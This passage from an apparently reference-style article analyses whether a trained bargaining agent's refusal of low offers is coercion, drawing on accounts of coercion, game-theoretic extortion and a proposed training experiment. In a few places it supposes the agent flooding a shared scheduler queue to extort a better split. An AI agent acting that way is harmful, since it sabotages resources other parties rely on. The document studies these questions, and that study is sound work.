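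Under the predicted baseline, whether B's refusal counts as a threat changes during training. Early on, B accepted 40 hours, so A could expect to keep 60, and a refusal left it 40 hours worse off than expected. After a thousand refusals, A expects only 20 hours when it offers 40, so the same refusal no longer counts as a threat. B would have turned a threat into normal practice just by repeating it, much as the slave owner did. The baseline can also work against B by treating a poorer offer as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Harry Frankfurt's reply to Nozick, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. B has in effect done the same by raising the minimum it will accept from 21 hours to 50.

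The moral baseline depends on what A is entitled to. If A is entitled only to the 20 hours it gets from the scheduler, B's refusal never leaves it worse off than it should be. If A is entitled to an equal share, a refusal that leaves it with 20 hours seems to put it below the baseline. But an equal-split rule gives A a claim to 50 hours only if B also gets 50, and if A insists on 60, it has rejected that condition. One could reply that A keeps its claim to 50 even while asking for more. On that view, B should answer A's offer of 40 by proposing 50 rather than letting the talks fail.

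### Rights, power and purpose

Alan Wertheimer's account of coercion is the most influential one with a moral baseline. On his account, P coerces Q if P proposes to leave Q worse off than Q ought to be, typically by violating Q's rights, and Q has no reasonable choice but to give in.

B's refusal normally fails the first part, because B has no duty to accept 40 hours. It would not fail if the owners had already agreed on a 60–40 split and B then held out for 50. The second part depends on A's needs. If A's job is worthless with less than 45 hours, the scheduler's 20 hours are useless to A, and A has no reasonable choice but to offer 50. The refusal still would not be coercive on Wertheimer's test, because A's need does not by itself give A a right to B's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe an uncomfortable consequence of this approach. If a drowning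 swimmer has no right to be saved, a passer-by can demand an exorbitant price for an easy rescue without coercing her.

Joan McGregor instead explains coercion in terms of bargaining power. The stronger party coerces the weaker if the weaker depends on the stronger, the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers a serious harm, and the stronger takes advantage of this. A and B depend on each other equally. When B refuses an offer of x hours, B loses x − 20 hours and A loses 80 − x, so at x = 50 each would lose 30. If B could share the 60 extra hours with a third agent, C, whenever its talks with A failed, A would still need B but B would no longer need A. Even then, B would hardly be taking advantage of its position if it asked for only half.

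Scott Anderson holds that a coercer uses its power to enforce its decisions about what others do, through force, violence or the threat of either. Anderson (2011) argues that this "enforcement approach" explains why a state's authority depends on its monopoly on the right to coerce. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts accounts focused on changes in the target's situation, such as Nozick's, with accounts focused on the coercer. B cannot enforce anything by refusing, because it only withholds its own agreement. Flooding the queue is closer to coercion, because it disables a machine that the other agent relies on.

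Power-based accounts, however, have trouble explaining commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that threats are generally useful only if carrying them out would hurt the coercer much less than the target. But if B has bound itself to demand 79 hours, it would lose 58 hours by refusing an offer of 78, while A would lose only two. By this measure B looks like the weaker party, yet its commitment gets it nearly everything.

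Grant Lamond thinks the distinctive wrong in coercive threats is proposing to do something because the target does not want it done. This fits B well if B values only hours, since refusing 40 benefits B only if A dislikes the result enough to offer more. But not every deliberate disadvantage needs a justification. The Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a host who seats a social rival between two bores at dinner. In *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, Reichberg and Syse also treat "coercion" as an ethically neutral term, although they see a moral presumption against it. They note that lawyers call wrongful coercion "duress". B's refusal could therefore be coercive without being wrong.

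### Arguments for and against

The case for calling the demand coercive is that refusing 40 hours leaves both agents worse off, so it makes sense only as pressure on A to offer more. If training reinforced B's refusals because A's later offers rose, B still refuses because that pressure worked. Stephen White argues that coercers unfairly make their targets responsible for whether the threat is carried out. A could make this complaint about B's rule, under which A must offer 50 or take responsibility for the 60 wasted hours, even though they are wasted only because B refuses low offers.

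A fair demand does not excuse every means of enforcing it. A party can extort fair treatment, for instance by threatening a flood to get 50 hours. If A resists, it loses even the 20 hours the scheduler owes it, so the threat meets the first part of Wertheimer's test. The threat probably meets the second part too, because A would have to choose between 50 hours and none.

One argument against calling B's demand coercive is that refusing, unlike flooding, leaves A with the scheduler's 20 hours, the same as if B had never negotiated with it. If A agrees to B's terms, it gets as much as B. A would also gain by adopting B's rule, because others would then have to offer it half. Two agents that both follow the rule waste no hours, unlike two that each hold out for 60.

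This argument works only if both agents mean the same thing by a fair share. It also shows only that B's rule would be a good general practice, and such a rule could still put pressure on A. Criminal law is a good general practice too, and most people consider it coercive. William Edmundson disagrees, arguing that if coercion requires leaving someone worse off than they ought to be, a just state does not coerce the people it threatens to punish.

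The two sides are thus partly answering different questions. B clearly puts pressure on A, but whether A can complain depends on A's rights. The Encyclopedia gives a reason to keep track of the pressure even when nobody can complain: a state can use the same means for just and unjust ends. Similarly, developers who can train B to hold out for 50 hours may be able to train it to hold out for 79.

### Extortion by promised payment

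An extorter can also threaten to reward someone. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 4/4 | 8/6 |
| Row plays Bottom | 6/8 | 10/10 |

Without interference, the players choose Bottom and Right and get 10 euros each. An outsider demands 2 euros from Row and threatens to pay Column 3 euros for playing Left if Row refuses. If Row refuses, Left becomes Column's better choice whatever Row does, and Row can get at most 6 euros. If Row pays, it keeps 8. The outsider could charge any fee below 4 euros, as long as it had committed to paying Column more than 2 euros for playing Left if Row refused.

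In another version, the promised payment goes to the victim. *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes an outsider who collects 3 euros from Row by promising to pay Row 2 euros whenever it plays Top. In a similar example from Ramírez and colleagues, the reward for playing Top is 3 euros. Column expects Row to take the reward, so it changes its move. This leaves Row with 7 instead of 10, even counting the reward, so Row would rather pay 2 euros than be offered it.

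Ramírez and colleagues calculate that in 56.25 per cent of games with two players and two actions each, an outsider can extort money from one player by paying the other. In about 17 per cent, the outsider can do it by paying the victim. Games in which both players get their best outcome are the most vulnerable, because both have something to protect. The results assume that the players are rational and self-interested and know this about each other. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that software agents on public blockchains may be exposed to such schemes, because contracts there can enforce the promised payments automatically.

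They call the scheme non-coercive because the outsider promises a reward, not a punishment. But philosophers who use a baseline look at what happens to the target, and if Row declines, it gets 6 instead of the 10 it would have had without the scheme. On Lamond's account the scheme is coercive too, since the outsider proposes to pay Column only because Row does not want that. The scheme might be non-coercive by Wertheimer's test, because Row normally has no right to stop others from paying Column.

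Both this outsider and B therefore threaten to do something they may be entitled to do. But without the outsider, Row would have 10 euros and no reason to pay anyone, whereas A would still have only 20 hours if B did not take part in the talks.

### The refusal, the policy, the training and the owner

Whether there is a threat, and who is making it, also depends on which part of B's history one examines.

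When B refuses an offer of 40 hours, it is responding to something A has already done. A has not complied, so this refusal alone is not coercion under Nozick's conditions. But a series of refusals can act as what Reichberg and Syse call an "action threat", meaning harm that signals more to come unless the target gives way. B's early refusals had this effect on A, even if B did not intend them as a signal.

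B's policy of rejecting anything under 50 hours has the conditional form of a threat, even if A never makes a low offer. The warning "violators will be prosecuted" has the same form, and *Notes to Coercion* classes it as a threat. But Reichberg and Syse hold that a threatener must deliberately make the target aware of the penalty, so a plan the target only overhears is not a threat. By this standard, B's owner may be making a threat by publishing the policy, but there would be no threat if A worked the policy out from a leaked copy of B's weights. A would offer 50 hours in both cases.

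Gideon Yaffe observes that coercers track their victims' compliance as well as producing it, and are usually ready to try another penalty if the first one fails. Once training has ended, a fixed policy of refusing 40 hours does not track compliance, because it continues whether or not the refusals still influence A. Training could have tracked compliance earlier, as a coercer does, by making refusals more likely when they led to better offers and less likely when they did not.

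However, B could have acquired the same policy in other ways. If its reward covered only one game at a time, its habit of refusing low offers survived only because A stopped making them before B learned to accept them. A developer could also have trained B on examples of refusals. Training reinforced the refusals for their effect on A only if B's reward included the better offers that followed.

A policy or a training process may not have intentions, but B's owner does. If the owner noticed that B held out for half and deployed it for that reason, the owner had the aim that Nozick's first condition requires. If the owner asked only for an agent that gets many hours and never checked how it got them, the owner may have been careless but did not have that aim. If anyone has a complaint, it is A's owner, whose job gets fewer hours.

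In an example by Martin Gunderson, which Reichberg and Syse quote, a dancer warns his partner if he says he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time, but threatens her if he says he will do it intentionally. Similarly, if B's habit of rejecting low offers arose by accident, B's owner is warning A by saying that B has this habit and that nobody can now change it. If the owner trained B to refuse low offers in order to be able to say this, the same words are closer to a threat.

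Coercion therefore requires an intention on Nozick's and Lamond's accounts. Wertheimer's test depends on A's rights and options, and much less on B's reason for refusing. Serena Olsaretti separates voluntariness from coercion. She considers a choice involuntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, and markets can put people in that position without anyone threatening them. If A's job needed 45 hours, its offer of 50 could be involuntary in this sense even if nobody had coerced A.

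### A test with partners that cannot adapt

The following test, which is original to this reference, checks whether B keeps refusing low offers when its refusals can no longer change what anyone offers. The experimenter would continue B's training, with hours as its only reward, but draw all the offers at random in advance, from 21 to 79 hours. Partners with a fixed strategy would not be enough, because a fixed strategy could include raising the offer after a refusal. For comparison, a copy of B would train for equally long with partners that adapt.

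B would average 50 hours by accepting everything, but only 42.6 by refusing anything under 50. Ordinary learning should therefore gradually eliminate the refusals. Weis and colleagues' results with fixed strategies also suggest this.

If the refusals fade only in the group with random offers, they depended on other agents' ability to adapt, which would support the view that they work as pressure. It would not prove that training reinforced them for that reason, since they might have lasted only because low offers had disappeared. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could train new agents that meet each partner only once, so that any better offers resulting from a refusal go to other agents. If the new agents learned to refuse only when they met the same partners again, the later offers probably reinforced the refusals.

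If B keeps refusing low offers even when they are random, it may have acquired a lasting dislike of unequal splits, perhaps from earlier training. By Elhauge's test, its announcement would then be a warning, because B would refuse even if it could not influence A. But B may also have stopped learning, since an agent that almost never accepts a low offer rarely finds out that accepting would earn it more. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would have to make B accept some low offers at random and check that it can still change other habits. Even if B does dislike unequal splits, an owner who instilled that dislike to gain leverage could still be guilty of coercion.

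The test cannot show whether a demand is fair, because an agent trained to hold out for 79 hours could produce either result. It also matters little on Wertheimer's account, which depends on A's rights rather than B's reasons for refusing. Finally, the test shows only how B responds to further training, and a language model might recognise the random offers as artificial and behave differently with real partners.

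### When each verdict holds

The case against calling B's demand coercion is strongest if B only refuses, the scheduler's 20 hours are safe, the agents need each other equally and both accept an equal split as the standard. Under these conditions, B does not coerce A on Wertheimer's account, however B acquired its rule. On an account based on purpose, B's owner coerces A's side, in the ethically neutral sense, if the owner trained or chose B in order to raise A's offers, though the owner may be justified in doing so. If nobody had that aim, A's side is under pressure but nobody is coercing it.

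On most accounts, the demand becomes coercive if B backs it with a flood. It may also be coercive if B's owner has worsened A's position beforehand. In David Zimmerman's example, an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance after preventing anyone from building boats the islander could leave on. Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the islander could have had without this interference. Suppose B's owner persuaded the operator to cut A's hours under the scheduler from 40 to 20. By Zimmerman's approach, the baseline is still 40 hours, and A ends up 20 hours below it if it refuses B's demand. Nash's rule would have given A 60 hours and B 40 before the cut, so B's demand for half is also unfair by that baseline.

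It is unclear whether B's demand is coercion if the agents disagree in good faith about what is fair, as when A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B follows Nash's. Unless the operator has published a rule in advance, A can claim that B is using the wasted hours to force more out of it, and B can reply that it is only refusing to take less than its share.
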